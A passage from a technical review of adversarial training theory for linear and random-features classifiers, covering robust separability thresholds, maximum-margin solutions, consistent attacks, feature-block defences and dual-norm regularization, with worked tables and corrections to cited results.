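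$$\frac{\langle\bar z,\hat\theta\rangle}{\|\bar z\|_2\,\|\hat\theta\|_2}\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon_t}{\|\bar z\|_2},\qquad \|\bar z\|_2\to\sqrt{V^2+1/\alpha}.$$

As $\varepsilon_t$ approaches $\|\bar z\|_2$, this forces $\hat\theta$ to point along $\bar z$. Beyond that value the trained weights are zero.

The direction of $\bar z$ is the best estimate of the teacher's direction if nothing is known about it in advance. Each $y_ix_i$ is a Gaussian vector centered at $\theta_0$, and their average $\bar z$ contains all the information that the training set has about $\theta_0$. A classifier with this direction has a standard (non-adversarial) test error of $\Phi\big(-V^2/\sqrt{V^2+1/\alpha}\big)$. For $V=1$ and $\alpha=2$, this is 20.7%, and the weights vanish at a budget of about 1.22. In this example, strong adversarial training recovers the direction of $\bar z$, which one could compute directly.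 With correlated noise, the plain average is no longer the best estimate.

In simulations of the generalized linear model with noiseless labels, by contrast, adversarial training hardly changed the robust error at a fixed $\alpha$, while more data lowered both errors substantially.

### Robust separability

A training set is robustly separable if some weight vector satisfies

$$y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon_t\|\theta\|_*>0\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

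The logistic loss without regularization then has no finite minimizer, because lengthening the weight vector keeps lowering the loss. The hinge loss reaches zero at a finite length, but many weight vectors attain that minimum.

Taheri and colleagues conjectured that, in both data models, the data abruptly stop being robustly separable above a threshold $\alpha_*$ that decreases with $\varepsilon_t$. They also conjectured that the saddle-point problem without a ridge penalty has a solution only above this threshold.

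Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, prove that the threshold exists for the Gaussian mixture and compute it. Rescaling $\theta$ turns robust separability into the requirement that every margin exceed one while $\|\theta\|_*\le1/\varepsilon_t$. Split $\theta$ into a component of length $b$ along $\theta_0$ and an orthogonal part of length at most $a$. Their formula for isotropic noise is

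$$\alpha_*=\max_{a\ge0,\;b}\;\frac{\omega(a,b)^2}{\mathbb E\Big[\big(1-bV+\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\;g\big)_+^2\Big]},$$

where $g$ is standard Gaussian and $(t)_+=\max(t,0)$. The numerator measures the size of the set of orthogonal parts that satisfy the norm constraint. Its square root $\omega$ is the spherical width, the expected largest inner product between a member of the set and a random unit vector. A stronger attacker shrinks the set and lowers the threshold. The published theorem prints a minimum in place of the maximum, but the paper's own special cases use a maximum.

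For $\ell_2$ attacks the formula simplifies to a search over the cosine $c$ between the separating vector and $\theta_0$:

$$\alpha_*=\max_{c}\;\frac{1-c^2}{\mathbb E\big[(g+\varepsilon_t-cV)_+^2\big]} .$$

The denominator is the average squared amount by which a point misses the required margin, for a direction chosen independently of the noise in the data. The numerator is the part of the weight vector that can adapt to that noise. Increasing $c$ makes the task easier but leaves less of the weight vector able to adapt. When $V=0$, the labels are random, and if $\varepsilon_t=0$ as well, the formula gives the classical threshold of two examples per weight.

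### The classifier on the separable side

Many directions separate the data below the threshold. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, which solves

$$\min_\theta\|\theta\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon_t\|\theta\|_*\ge1\quad\text{for every } i .$$

They then compute its accuracy from a min-max problem over seven scalars. Their convergence result covers the logistic and exponential losses. They also list the hinge loss, but its gradient vanishes once every shifted margin exceeds one, so gradient descent can stop at solutions other than the maximum-margin one. A vanishing ridge penalty does select the maximum-margin solution, so the hinge-loss results of Taheri and colleagues are comparable.

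An $\ell_2$ attack lowers the margin of every unit vector by the same amount, $\varepsilon_t$, so the best direction is still the ordinary maximum-margin direction. Adversarial training therefore has no effect on standard accuracy as long as the data remain robustly separable.

By the same reasoning, the threshold formula also describes the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. The classifier's margin is the largest budget at which the data are separable, and its cosine with the teacher is the maximizing $c$. Solving the formula for $V=1$ gives the following table. The last column shows the standard error of the averaging classifier $\bar z$ at the same sample ratio.

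| Budget $\varepsilon_t$ | Threshold $\alpha_*$ | Cosine $c$ | Maximum-margin standard error at $\alpha_*$ | Averaging standard error at $\alpha_*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | 0.61 | 27.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.58 | 28.1% | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 28.8% | 21.9% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 30.8% | 25.9% |

At $\alpha=2.12$, for instance, the standard error stays at 28.1% as the training budget rises from 0 to 0.3. Beyond 0.3, the data are no longer robustly separable, and the error can fall. It approaches 20.5% near a budget of 1.21, just before the weights vanish.

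Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plot this flat stretch followed by a rise in standard accuracy. They compare the theory with gradient descent at $d=400$, averaged over 100 trials, and find a near-perfect match. Robust accuracy falls throughout their $\ell_2$ plots, but the test budget rises with the training budget in these plots, so the decline does not mean that adversarial training harms robustness.

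For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the margin reduction depends on the direction of the weights, so adversarial training changes the maximum-margin classifier and lowers standard accuracy in the separable regime. Once the budget is large enough to make the data non-separable, standard accuracy rises and then falls as the budget grows, and the turning point depends on $\alpha$. Someone who tests only a few budgets could therefore conclude that adversarial training helps accuracy or that it hurts, depending on which budgets they try.

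These theorems do not settle the conjecture for the generalized linear model. With noiseless labels, the ordinary threshold is infinite because the teacher separates any number of examples. This changes with a positive budget, because a large data set contains inputs arbitrarily close to the teacher's boundary.

### Why double descent does not appear

In regression, the standard risk peaks near the interpolation threshold. Taheri and colleagues found no such peak with the hinge loss for any training or test budget. Both errors kept falling as $\alpha$ increased, with a second sharp drop just above the robust separability threshold. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi likewise found that standard accuracy only decreases as the number of weights per example grows, but at different rates on either side of the threshold.

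The table is consistent with this pattern. Between $\alpha=0.72$ and $\alpha=3.70$, where the unperturbed data are separable, the maximum-margin classifier's error falls only from 30.8% to 27.0%. At the end of this range, the classifier's weights grow without bound, but their direction changes smoothly.

The choice of loss matters as well as the task. Squared loss applied to the labels $\pm1$ penalizes a margin of 3 as much as a margin of $-1$. Near $\alpha=1$, least squares has to bring every margin close to exactly one, and the required inversion amplifies noise as it does in regression. On the isotropic mixture, random matrix theory gives the standard error of this classifier for $\alpha>1$ as

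$$\Phi\left(-\frac{V^2\sqrt{1-1/\alpha}}{\sqrt{V^2+1/\alpha}}\right).$$

The error rises to 50% as $\alpha$ approaches one, where the maximum-margin classifier has an error of about 30% for $V=1$. The hinge loss is zero for margins above one, so the classifier can separate the data without matching each label exactly.

Double descent can still occur with a decreasing loss in some settings. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi point to earlier work on classification without an attacker, in which double descent appears when the learner sees only some of the relevant features. In that case, adding features reduces the mismatch between the model and the data as well as increasing the number of weights.

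### Attacks that preserve the true label

The robust error also counts perturbations that change the correct answer (the teacher's output), so even a perfect student has a positive robust error. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* separates these from consistent attacks, which change the student's prediction but not the teacher's output. For a linear teacher, a consistent attack must be orthogonal to $\theta_0$, the same restriction that Donhauser and colleagues used in regression.

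The paper introduces two error measures. The consistent robust error is the probability of a wrong prediction after the worst consistent attack, including on points the student misclassified before the attack. The consistent boundary error counts only points the student classified correctly before the attack.

An attacker restricted in this way can exploit only $\hat\theta_\perp$, the part of the student's weights orthogonal to the teacher. For an $\ell_2$ attack, a consistent perturbation can flip the prediction at $x$ exactly when

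$$\varepsilon_g\|\hat\theta_\perp\|_2\ge|\langle\hat\theta,x\rangle| ,$$

up to ties. For other norms, $\min_t\|\hat\theta_\perp-t\theta_0\|_*$ replaces $\|\hat\theta_\perp\|_2$. The minimum over $t$ accounts for the restriction to directions that do not change the teacher's output.

In the proportional limit, the length of $\hat\theta_\perp$ divided by $\sqrt d$ tends to $\sqrt{q-m^2}$ when $\rho=1$. The ordinary robust error contains $\sqrt q$ in the same place. For isotropic inputs, noiseless labels and $\ell_2$ attacks, the scaled attack therefore falls from $\varepsilon_g$ to $\varepsilon_g\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and the limit is

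$$\text{consistent robust error}=\frac{\arccos c}{\pi}+2\int_0^{\varepsilon_g\sqrt{1-c^2}}\phi(\nu)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\nu}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)d\nu .$$

The integral is the consistent boundary error. With $\varepsilon_g=0.3$, it compares with the ordinary boundary error as follows.

| Cosine | Boundary error | Consistent boundary error | Robust error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
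| 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.459 | 0.442 |
| 0.8 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.341 | 0.283 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.058 | 0.290 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0 | 0.236 | 0 |

Better alignment raises the ordinary boundary error but lowers the consistent boundary error. Much of an accurate student's apparent vulnerability therefore comes from perturbations that cross the teacher's boundary.

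The paper's curves for trained classifiers agree with this. All three error measures fall as $\alpha$ grows, and the consistent robust error starts at the same value as the ordinary one but decreases faster. With a finite sample ratio, even the best estimator of a dense teacher has a cosine below one, so more data can shrink the consistent errors toward zero but not eliminate them.

The definition is stricter than preserving the label. It excludes attacks that change the teacher's output without changing its sign, so the consistent errors are lower bounds on vulnerability to all label-preserving perturbations.

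### Consistent attacks on overparametrized models

To study overparametrization, the paper uses a noiseless teacher that labels a vector of $d$ latent variables. The student sees $p$ features formed from these variables plus independent noise. The attacker perturbs the latent variables without changing the teacher's output. With the training budget and the ridge penalty both tuned, the consistent robust error falls as $p/n$ increases, while the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stay nearly constant or rise slightly.

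The consistent robust error falls because the standard error falls by more than the boundary error rises. A larger model can therefore make fewer mistakes under attack, although an attacker can flip slightly more of the points that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Conflicting reports on whether overparametrization helps or hurts robustness can both be correct if they use different measures.

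The same trends appeared when a two-layer neural network with 256 hidden units replaced the linear student, using between 1,000 and 16,000 features. On two image classification tasks with labels from a fitted teacher, the consistent boundary error again rose with overparametrization. The consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data.

A 2026 revision of *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* adds that both consistent measures eventually reverse direction as $p/n\to\infty$ with $n/d$ fixed. In the derivation, the student's alignment with the teacher goes to zero, which would push the standard error to 50%. This looks like a normalization error. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, the feature noise in a new input is nearly orthogonal to the noise in the training inputs and barely affects the prediction. Averaging the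 training inputs multiplied by their labels then gives a classifier whose output correlates with the teacher's at $\sqrt{2\alpha/(2\alpha+\pi)}$, about 0.62 at $\alpha=1$, regardless of how many features are added. Logistic regression with a strong ridge penalty gives nearly this average, so its alignment cannot vanish in the limit.

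## How attack geometry and regularization interact

With isotropic inputs and an $\ell_2$ attacker, all features are alike, and the learner can only choose how strongly to defend. In real data, some features vary much more than others. As in regression, an attacker who can move every feature equally far does more damage through those that vary less. The learner then also has to choose which features to defend and which weights to penalize.

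### The block feature model

Tanner and colleagues published a model of this situation at AISTATS, a machine learning conference, in May 2025. It divides the features into blocks. Block $\ell$ holds a fraction $\varphi_\ell$ of the features, and four positive numbers describe it:

- $\psi_\ell$ is the variance of its features.
- $t_\ell$ is the mean square of the teacher's weights on them, which sets their relevance to the label.
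- $\Upsilon_\ell$ is their exposure, meaning how far the attacker can move them at test time.
- $\Delta_\ell$ is their level of defence, meaning how far the simulated attacker can move them during training.

The exposures form the diagonal of the test attacker's matrix, and the defences form the diagonal of the matrix used in training. Tanner and colleagues normalize both matrices, so $\Delta_\ell$ describes how the learner divides a fixed amount of defence, and $\varepsilon_t$ sets the overall strength of that defence.

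The usefulness of a block is the average product of the label and the block's contribution to the teacher's output. Its robustness is the same average after the worst attack on that block. If Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$ affects the labels, these are

$$U_\ell=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{\varphi_\ell\psi_\ell t_\ell}{\sqrt{\rho+\tau^2}},\qquad R_\ell=U_\ell-\varepsilon_g\sqrt{\varphi_\ell\Upsilon_\ell t_\ell},\qquad \rho=\sum_\ell\varphi_\ell\psi_\ell t_\ell .$$

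A block can be useful without being robust. For example, with noiseless labels, two blocks of equal size with variances 5 and 0.2 and teacher weights of mean square 0.2 and 5, respectively, each have a usefulness of 0.40. If the attacker treats all features alike ($\Upsilon_\ell=1$) and has a test budget of 0.2, the robustness is 0.34 for the high-variance block and 0.08 for the low-variance block.

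The scaled attack $\kappa$, which is the attacker's reach relative to the spread of the student's outputs, has a simple form in this model:

$$\kappa^2=\varepsilon_g^2\sum_\ell v_\ell\,\frac{\Upsilon_\ell}{\psi_\ell},$$

where $v_\ell$ is the share of the student's output variance that comes from block $\ell$. A student is vulnerable to the extent that its predictions depend on features with high exposure and low variance.

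### One type of feature

With a single block, $\kappa$ is the same for every student. Tanner and colleagues prove that changing the training budget $\varepsilon_t$ then changes the standard and robust errors by at most a constant divided by $\alpha$. With unlimited data, the trained weights are a multiple of the teacher for any training budget, and the errors depend only on the direction of the weights.

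The result fails when the training budget is large enough, because the trained weights become zero. With plentiful data and the logistic loss, this happens once the teacher's robustness, calculated with the training budget and defence, is no longer positive. If $\psi=t=\Delta=1$ and the labels have little noise, the weights become zero at $\varepsilon_t\approx0.80$.

As $\alpha$ grows, the robust error tends to a constant, which is zero only if there is neither label noise nor an attacker. In simulations with $\tau=0.05$ and $\varepsilon_g=0.2$, Tanner and colleagues found that the final standard error depended mainly on usefulness and the final boundary error mainly on robustness. The formulas give the same pattern. For $\psi=0.5$ and $t=2$, the standard error tends to 1.6% and the boundary error to 20.7%. Changing to $\psi=2$ and $t=0.5$ leaves the usefulness and the standard error unchanged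 but lowers the boundary error to 9.7%.

### Moving the defence between blocks

With several blocks, adversarial training changes the direction of the weights even when data are unlimited. If the ridge penalty is negligible, the large-$\alpha$ equations give the trained weights on block $\ell$ as the teacher's weights multiplied by a factor proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\Delta_\ell/\psi_\ell}.$$

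The ratio $\beta=\hat P/\hat V$ is the same for all blocks. It is zero for ordinary training and positive for adversarial training. A block therefore loses more weight if it has a strong defence or a low variance.

The next table applies the error formulas to the two-block example. The first column gives the factor on the low-variance, non-robust block divided by the factor on the robust block.

| Relative factor | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
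|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the teacher) | 0% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 19.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 10.6% | 20.9% |
| 0.2 | 18.7% | 5.3% | 24.0% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

The robust error is lowest at a relative factor of about 0.55. Ignoring the non-robust block altogether is worse than using the teacher, because that block contains half the information about the label.

Tanner and colleagues prove that, to first order, shifting a little defence from the robust block to the non-robust one at a fixed training budget raises the standard error and lowers the boundary error. They assume a uniform attacker and a starting point at which $\Delta_\ell/\psi_\ell$ is at least as large for the non-robust block as for the robust one. Their proposition is printed with the opposite sign for the shift, but the expansions in their appendix support the version given here.

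The proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that a large enough shift in the defence makes the resulting change in $\beta$ negligible, but that change grows in proportion to the shift, so its relative importance stays the same. The direct effect does have the stated sign, and the paper's simulations agree with the prediction.

Whether the robust error falls depends on how much $\kappa$ and the cosine $c$ between student and teacher decrease. Differentiating the robust error gives the condition

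$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\kappa}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)|d\kappa|\;>\;\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{e^{-c^2\kappa^2/(2(1-c^2))}}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\;|dc| .$$

The left side is proportional to the gain from a shorter reach, and the right side is proportional to the loss from worse alignment. Tanner and colleagues' inequality omits the ratio of the two changes. Its direction is also reversed, which is correct for a shift towards the robust block.

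In the example, at a relative factor of 0.8, the left side is 0.39 and the right side is 0.02 per unit change in the factor, so defending the non-robust block more lowers the robust error. At 0.5, the two sides are 0.42 and 0.52, so defending it more raises the error. If the student has already lost some alignment and the test attacker is very weak, the left side is close to zero and further defence also raises the robust error.

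Tanner and colleagues simulated two blocks with variances 5 and 0.2 at dimension 1000, with the defence in proportions 2:1, 1:1 and 1:2. At large $\alpha$, defending the non-robust block more strongly raised the standard error and lowered the boundary error, but the robust error did not always move in the same direction. Training against a single gradient step gave a similar pattern, with wider gaps between the three defences.

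These comparisons use the same training budget $\varepsilon_t$ for every defence. In a two-block model with unlimited data, the classifier's errors depend only on the relative factor. All three defences can reach the best value of this factor at some $\varepsilon_t$, so tuning $\varepsilon_t$ separately for each would remove the differences between them.

With more than two blocks, the choice of defence matters even after tuning. The robust error falls with $c$ and rises with $\kappa$, so the best linear classifier has the largest possible $c$ for its value of $\kappa$. The weights that maximize $c$ at fixed $\kappa$ have the factor above, but with the exposure $\Upsilon_\ell$ in place of $\Delta_\ell$. With unlimited data, defending each feature in proportion to its exposure and tuning $\varepsilon_t$ therefore gives the lowest robust error of any linear classifier.

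This helps explain why Tanner and colleagues found uniform defence effective, since their attacker was uniform too. Even a uniform defence reduces the weights on low-variance features most, because the factor depends on $\Delta_\ell/\psi_\ell$.

### Attacks along and across the teacher's direction

A student can be immune to some attacks without losing accuracy. Suppose the attacker can move inputs only along a direction $u$ orthogonal to the teacher. The shift in the student's output is proportional to $\langle u,\hat\theta\rangle$, so a student with no weight along $u$ is immune. The teacher also has no weight along $u$, so requiring this of the student does not exclude the most accurate classifier. Adversarial training with the defence concentrated on $u$ pushes the student's weight along $u$ towards zero, as does a ridge penalty on that direction alone.

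If the attack is instead along the teacher and the inputs are isotropic, the scaled attack is $\kappa=\varepsilon_gc$, which the student can reduce only by turning away from the teacher. With $\varepsilon_g=0.3$ and noiseless labels, lowering the cosine $c$ from 1 to 0.995 raises the standard error from 0 to 3.2% but lowers the robust error only from 23.6% to 23.5%. At a cosine of 0.98, the robust error is higher than at a cosine of 1.

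Tanner and colleagues tested both cases at $\alpha=100$, using the same matrix for attack and defence. When the strongest attack directions were orthogonal to the teacher on average, raising the training budget $\varepsilon_t$ brought the boundary error to zero, leaving only the standard error. When a leading direction was aligned with the teacher, the robust error was lowest at one value of $\varepsilon_t$, which a practitioner would have to find by cross-validation.

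### Checks on image data

To look for non-robust features in real images, Tanner and colleagues replaced the pixels with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels ordered by variance. They trained linear classifiers to separate automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10 using 2,500 components, and odd from even class labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using 500. They then measured how well each component kept its relation to the label under attack and divided the components into robust and non-robust.

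| Components under attack | Robust error, CIFAR-10 | Robust error, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| none (standard error) | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| all | 26.45% | 6.35% |
| robust only | 22.30% | 4.27% |
| non-robust only | 26.45% | 5.95% |

Nearly all the damage comes through the non-robust components, but Tanner and colleagues chose the line between robust and non-robust components by hand so that the non-robust ones would account for most of the boundary error. The experiment shows that such a division exists in both data sets, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

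They also compared three defences and found that a uniform defence and one inversely proportional to each component's variance worked better than one proportional to the variance. On CIFAR-10, the standard errors were 19.5%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. Defending low-variance components improved clean accuracy, whereas the theory for unlimited data predicts a loss. The difference is probably due to scarce data. The training error was only about 7%, a sign of overfitting, and CIFAR-10 has four training images from these two classes for every component. On Fashion-MNIST, the standard errors of the three defences differed by at most 0.04 percentage points, too little to rank them.

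### Regularizers for each attack

When data are scarce, the explicit penalty on the weights also shapes the classifier. Tanner and colleagues used only a ridge penalty. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Vilucchio and colleagues ask which type of penalty is best for a given attack. They use Gaussian comparison to derive exact equations for $\ell_p$ attacks combined with the penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|^r$, for any $p>1$ and $r\ge1$.

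For isotropic inputs, the limiting equations describe the trained weights one coordinate at a time. Each weight behaves like the solution of

$$\min_w\;\frac{\hat V}{2}(w-h)^2+\lambda|w|^r+\hat P|w|^{p^*},\qquad h=\frac{\hat m\,\theta_{0,j}+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi}{\hat V},$$

where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $p^*$ is the exponent of the dual norm. The data supply $h$, a noisy and rescaled version of the teacher's weight. Training against the attack adds a penalty of its own, with exponent $p^*$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack therefore adds an $\ell_1$ penalty and an $\ell_2$ attack a ridge penalty.

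Differentiating the attacker's shift gives the strength of the added penalty. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the training budget after removing its scaling with dimension and $P$ is the average of $|\hat\theta_j|^{p^*}$, then

$$\hat P=\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon_0}{p^*}\,P^{-1/p}\;\mathbb E[y f],$$

where $f$ is the pull of a training example, as in message passing. The published equation multiplies by $p^*$ instead of dividing. The two versions agree for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where $p^*=1$.

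The equations for ellipsoidal attacks work the same way if the covariance, attack and penalty matrices share their eigenvectors. Let $\omega_j$ be the input variance along eigenvector $j$, $s_j$ the attack matrix's eigenvalue (larger where the attacker can move further) and $a_j$ the relative strength of the ridge penalty. The total pull towards zero in that direction is $\lambda a_j+\hat Ps_j$, and the pull towards the data is $\hat V\omega_j$.

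When the explicit penalty is based on the dual norm of the attack ($r=p^*$ in the $\ell_p$ case, $a_j=s_j$ in the ellipsoidal case), it combines with the attack's penalty into a single penalty of strength $\lambda+\hat P$. The learner can then adjust this protection through $\lambda$ without training against a stronger attacker.

### Scarce data and strong attacks

Vilucchio and colleagues compared $\ell_r$ penalties with $r=1$, 2 and 3 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.2, tuning $\lambda$ for each. They checked the curves against simulations at dimension 1000 with ten random seeds. When $\alpha$ was small, the $\ell_1$ penalty gave the lowest robust error. Its advantage came from the boundary error, which approached zero as $\alpha$ decreased for $r=1$ but not for $r=2$ or 3.

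For a given root-mean-square weight, sparse weights reduce how far an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift the model's output. With very few examples, the noise in $h$ dominates the teacher, and the ratio of the mean absolute weight to the root-mean-square weight is about 0.80 for a ridge penalty and 0.92 for $r=3$. An $\ell_1$ penalty can set almost all weights to zero. If only 1% are nonzero, the ratio is at most 0.1.

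At a budget of 0.2 and a cosine near zero, these ratios correspond to boundary errors of about 6.4% for the ridge penalty, 7.3% for $r=3$ and at most 0.8% for the sparse weights. But the standard error of all three classifiers is close to 50%, and a classifier that always predicts the same class also has a robust error of 50%. The advantage of the $\ell_1$ penalty at the smallest sample ratios is therefore mostly that it avoids doing worse than chance.

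Comparisons at moderate sample ratios are more useful. One map plots the difference in performance between the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties for $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 and attack budgets up to 0.5. The $\ell_1$ penalty does better when the attack is strong and data are scarce, while $\ell_2$ does better with weak attacks or more data. The color scale extends to a lead of 10 percentage points for $\ell_1$ and 4 points for $\ell_2$.

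At $\alpha=1$, the best exponent moved smoothly from $r=2$ to $r=1$ as the attack budget grew. A ridge penalty ($r=2$) works well for estimating a teacher with many weights of similar size, but a smaller exponent produces sparser weights and limits how far the attacker can shift the model's output, which matters more as the budget grows.

For ellipsoidal attacks, the dual-norm penalty had lower robust error than both a ridge penalty and a penalty with the inverse matrix, which is weakest where the attacker is strongest. This held at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the gap grew with the budget. The 2024 preprint called the benefits of dual-norm regularization significant, but the published version drops that word.

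### Comparison with Rademacher bounds

Vilucchio and colleagues also support the dual norm with bounds that hold for any data distribution. The bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best predictor in a class can match random $\pm1$ labels on the training inputs. A low complexity limits the gap between training and test error. For predictors $\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|_2\le W$ and an ellipsoidal attack, the complexity is at most

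$$\frac{W\max_i\|x_i\|_2}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\sqrt{s_{\max}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the attack matrix. If $W$ instead limits the dual norm of the weights, the factor $\sqrt{s_{\max}}$ disappears. On this basis, Vilucchio and colleagues expect dual-norm regularization to control the robust error better.

The comparison is imperfect because the limit $W$ has a different meaning in the two classes and the first term also changes. The changed term uses an input norm that gives more weight to directions where the attacker is weak, which can make the term larger.

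The bounds are also too loose to be informative at the sample ratios in the plots. A standard Gaussian input has length close to $\sqrt d$, so the first term is about $W/\sqrt\alpha$. The bound on the robust error contains twice the complexity, which is already about 2 for $W=1$ and $\alpha=1$, while an error rate is at most 1.

In the proportional limit with a fixed range of eigenvalues, the attack term goes to zero like $1/\sqrt n$ while the first term stays constant. The attack lowers every margin by the same amount in training and at test time, so it adds almost nothing to the gap between training and test error. The exact curves still differ by several percentage points between penalties. The bounds favor the same type of penalty as these curves, but they cannot predict the size of its advantage or the exponents between 1 and 2 that are best at intermediate budgets.

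### Adversarial training compared with explicit regularization

Since the attack acts partly as a penalty, one might ask whether adversarial training is only a form of regularization. For small budgets, a Taylor expansion supports this view. Write $\mu_i$ for the clean margin of example $i$ and $s=\varepsilon_t\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta/d}$ for the attacker's shift. Then

$$\sum_i g(\mu_i-s)\approx\sum_i g(\mu_i)+s\sum_i|g'(\mu_i)|+\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i g''(\mu_i).$$

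The first term is the ordinary training loss. The other terms penalize the norm of the weights and its square, with coefficients that depend on the data. For the logistic loss, $|g'|$ is largest for misclassified examples, so the norm penalty grows when the fit is poor, as it does with squared loss.

Tanner and colleagues reach a similar form by a rougher route. They expand the logistic loss around zero for the examples whose shifted margin is negative and ignore the attack on the others. Treating the coefficients as constants gives the approximate problem

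$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i g(\mu_i)+\tilde\lambda_1\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}+\tilde\lambda_2\,\theta^\top\Sigma\theta .$$

The approximate problem produced learning curves that resembled those of true adversarial training, but it was less stable numerically. Unlike a ridge penalty, the penalty on the norm itself has a kink at $\theta=0$ and can set all the weights to zero at once, as a strong training attack does.

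They then tested whether tuning an ordinary ridge penalty makes the training budget $\varepsilon_t$ irrelevant. With isotropic inputs, an $\ell_2$ attack and the logistic loss, they chose the $\lambda$ that minimized the standard error for each $\varepsilon_t$, but the minimized error still depended on $\varepsilon_t$.

This dependence arises because, in this setting, adversarial training replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda+\hat P$ and the loss $g(\mu)$ with $g(\mu-s)$ in the saddle-point equations. Tuning $\lambda$ can compensate for the added penalty, as long as $\hat P$ alone is not already too large, but it cannot undo the shift in the loss.

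How much the shift matters depends on the loss. For the hinge loss,

$$\max(1+s-\mu,\,0)=(1+s)\,\max\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{1+s},\,0\Big),$$

so shifting the loss has the same effect as rescaling the weights, which does not move the decision boundary. For an $\ell_2$ attack, the adversarially trained classifier is then exactly the one that ordinary training would return with a ridge penalty of $(\lambda+\hat P)(1+s)$. Adversarial training with the hinge loss therefore cannot find a better classifier than ordinary training with a well-tuned ridge penalty. For an ellipsoidal attack, the same argument gives ordinary training with a ridge penalty plus a dual-norm penalty, which an isotropic ridge penalty alone generally cannot reproduce.

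The logistic loss lacks this scaling property, so Tanner and colleagues still saw an effect of $\varepsilon_t$ after tuning. Adversarial training with squared loss doesn't reduce to ridge regression either, because it sets some residuals exactly to zero, but the two methods were almost equally accurate in the earlier regression example.

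## Random features and overparametrization

A linear model has one weight per input dimension, so raising the number of weights per example also raises the dimension of the inputs. To study model size alone, Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, use a random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and stays fixed:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}a_\ell\,s(\langle w_\ell,x\rangle),\qquad s(z)=\max(z,0)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

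The $w_\ell$ are uniformly random unit vectors and form the rows of a matrix $W$. Training adjusts only the output weights $a$. The activation $s$ is a ReLU (zero for negative arguments and linear for positive ones), shifted so that every feature has mean zero. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced such models in 2007 to scale kernel methods to large data sets.

The model has two ratios, the sample ratio $\alpha=n/d$ and the number of features per input dimension, $\psi=N/d$. Raising $\psi$ at fixed $\alpha$ adds parameters without changing the data. The labels come from the same noisy linear teacher as before, with $\rho=1$, and an $\ell_2$ attacker perturbs the input $x$.

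### The attack on a nonlinear model

The output is linear in $a$, so the adversarial loss is still convex in $a$. But the output is not linear in $x$, so the attacker's problem no longer has an exact closed form. Hassani and Javanmard recover one in the proportional limit.

A perturbation $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$ changes the inputs to the $N$ units by $W\delta$, a vector of bounded length. A typical unit's input therefore moves by only about $1/\sqrt d$, too little to cross the kink of the ReLU at zero unless it was already very close. Hassani and Javanmard show that the exceptional units number at most about $d^{2/3}\log d$ and change the output by at most a constant times $d^{-1/6}\log d$, provided that no single output weight is too large. Within the attacker's reach the network is thus almost linear, and the worst residual is

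$$|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2,\qquad \nabla f(x)=\sum_{\ell:\,\langle w_\ell,x\rangle>0}a_\ell w_\ell .$$

The error bound shrinks so slowly that, even with a constant of one, it stays above one until $d$ reaches about 24 million. The bound appears pessimistic, because models trained by gradient descent at $d=100$ and $n=300$ closely matched the limiting risk.

The gradient depends on which units are active at $x$, but its length is nearly the same for all but a vanishing share of the training points. About half of the units are active at any input, so the average gradient is $w=\tfrac12W^\top a$. Random variation in which units are active adds to the squared length. For large $d$, the matrix formula in the paper simplifies to

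$$A^2=\|w\|_2^2+\tfrac14\|a\|_2^2 ,$$

where $A$ is the common length of the gradient. The training loss becomes an average of $(|r_i|+\varepsilon A)^2$, as in linear regression, with $A$ in place of the norm of the weights.

### Gaussian equivalence

The features are still nonlinear functions of the input, so they are not Gaussian. The activation splits into a linear part and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

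$$s(z)=\tfrac12z+\mu\,s_\perp(z),\qquad \mu^2=\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.091 .$$

Gaussian equivalence means that replacing the remainders with independent Gaussian noise $u$ does not change the limiting errors. The feature vector is then $\tfrac12Wx+\mu u$, which gives a linear model with noisy features. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proposed this approach for adversarial training in 2020.

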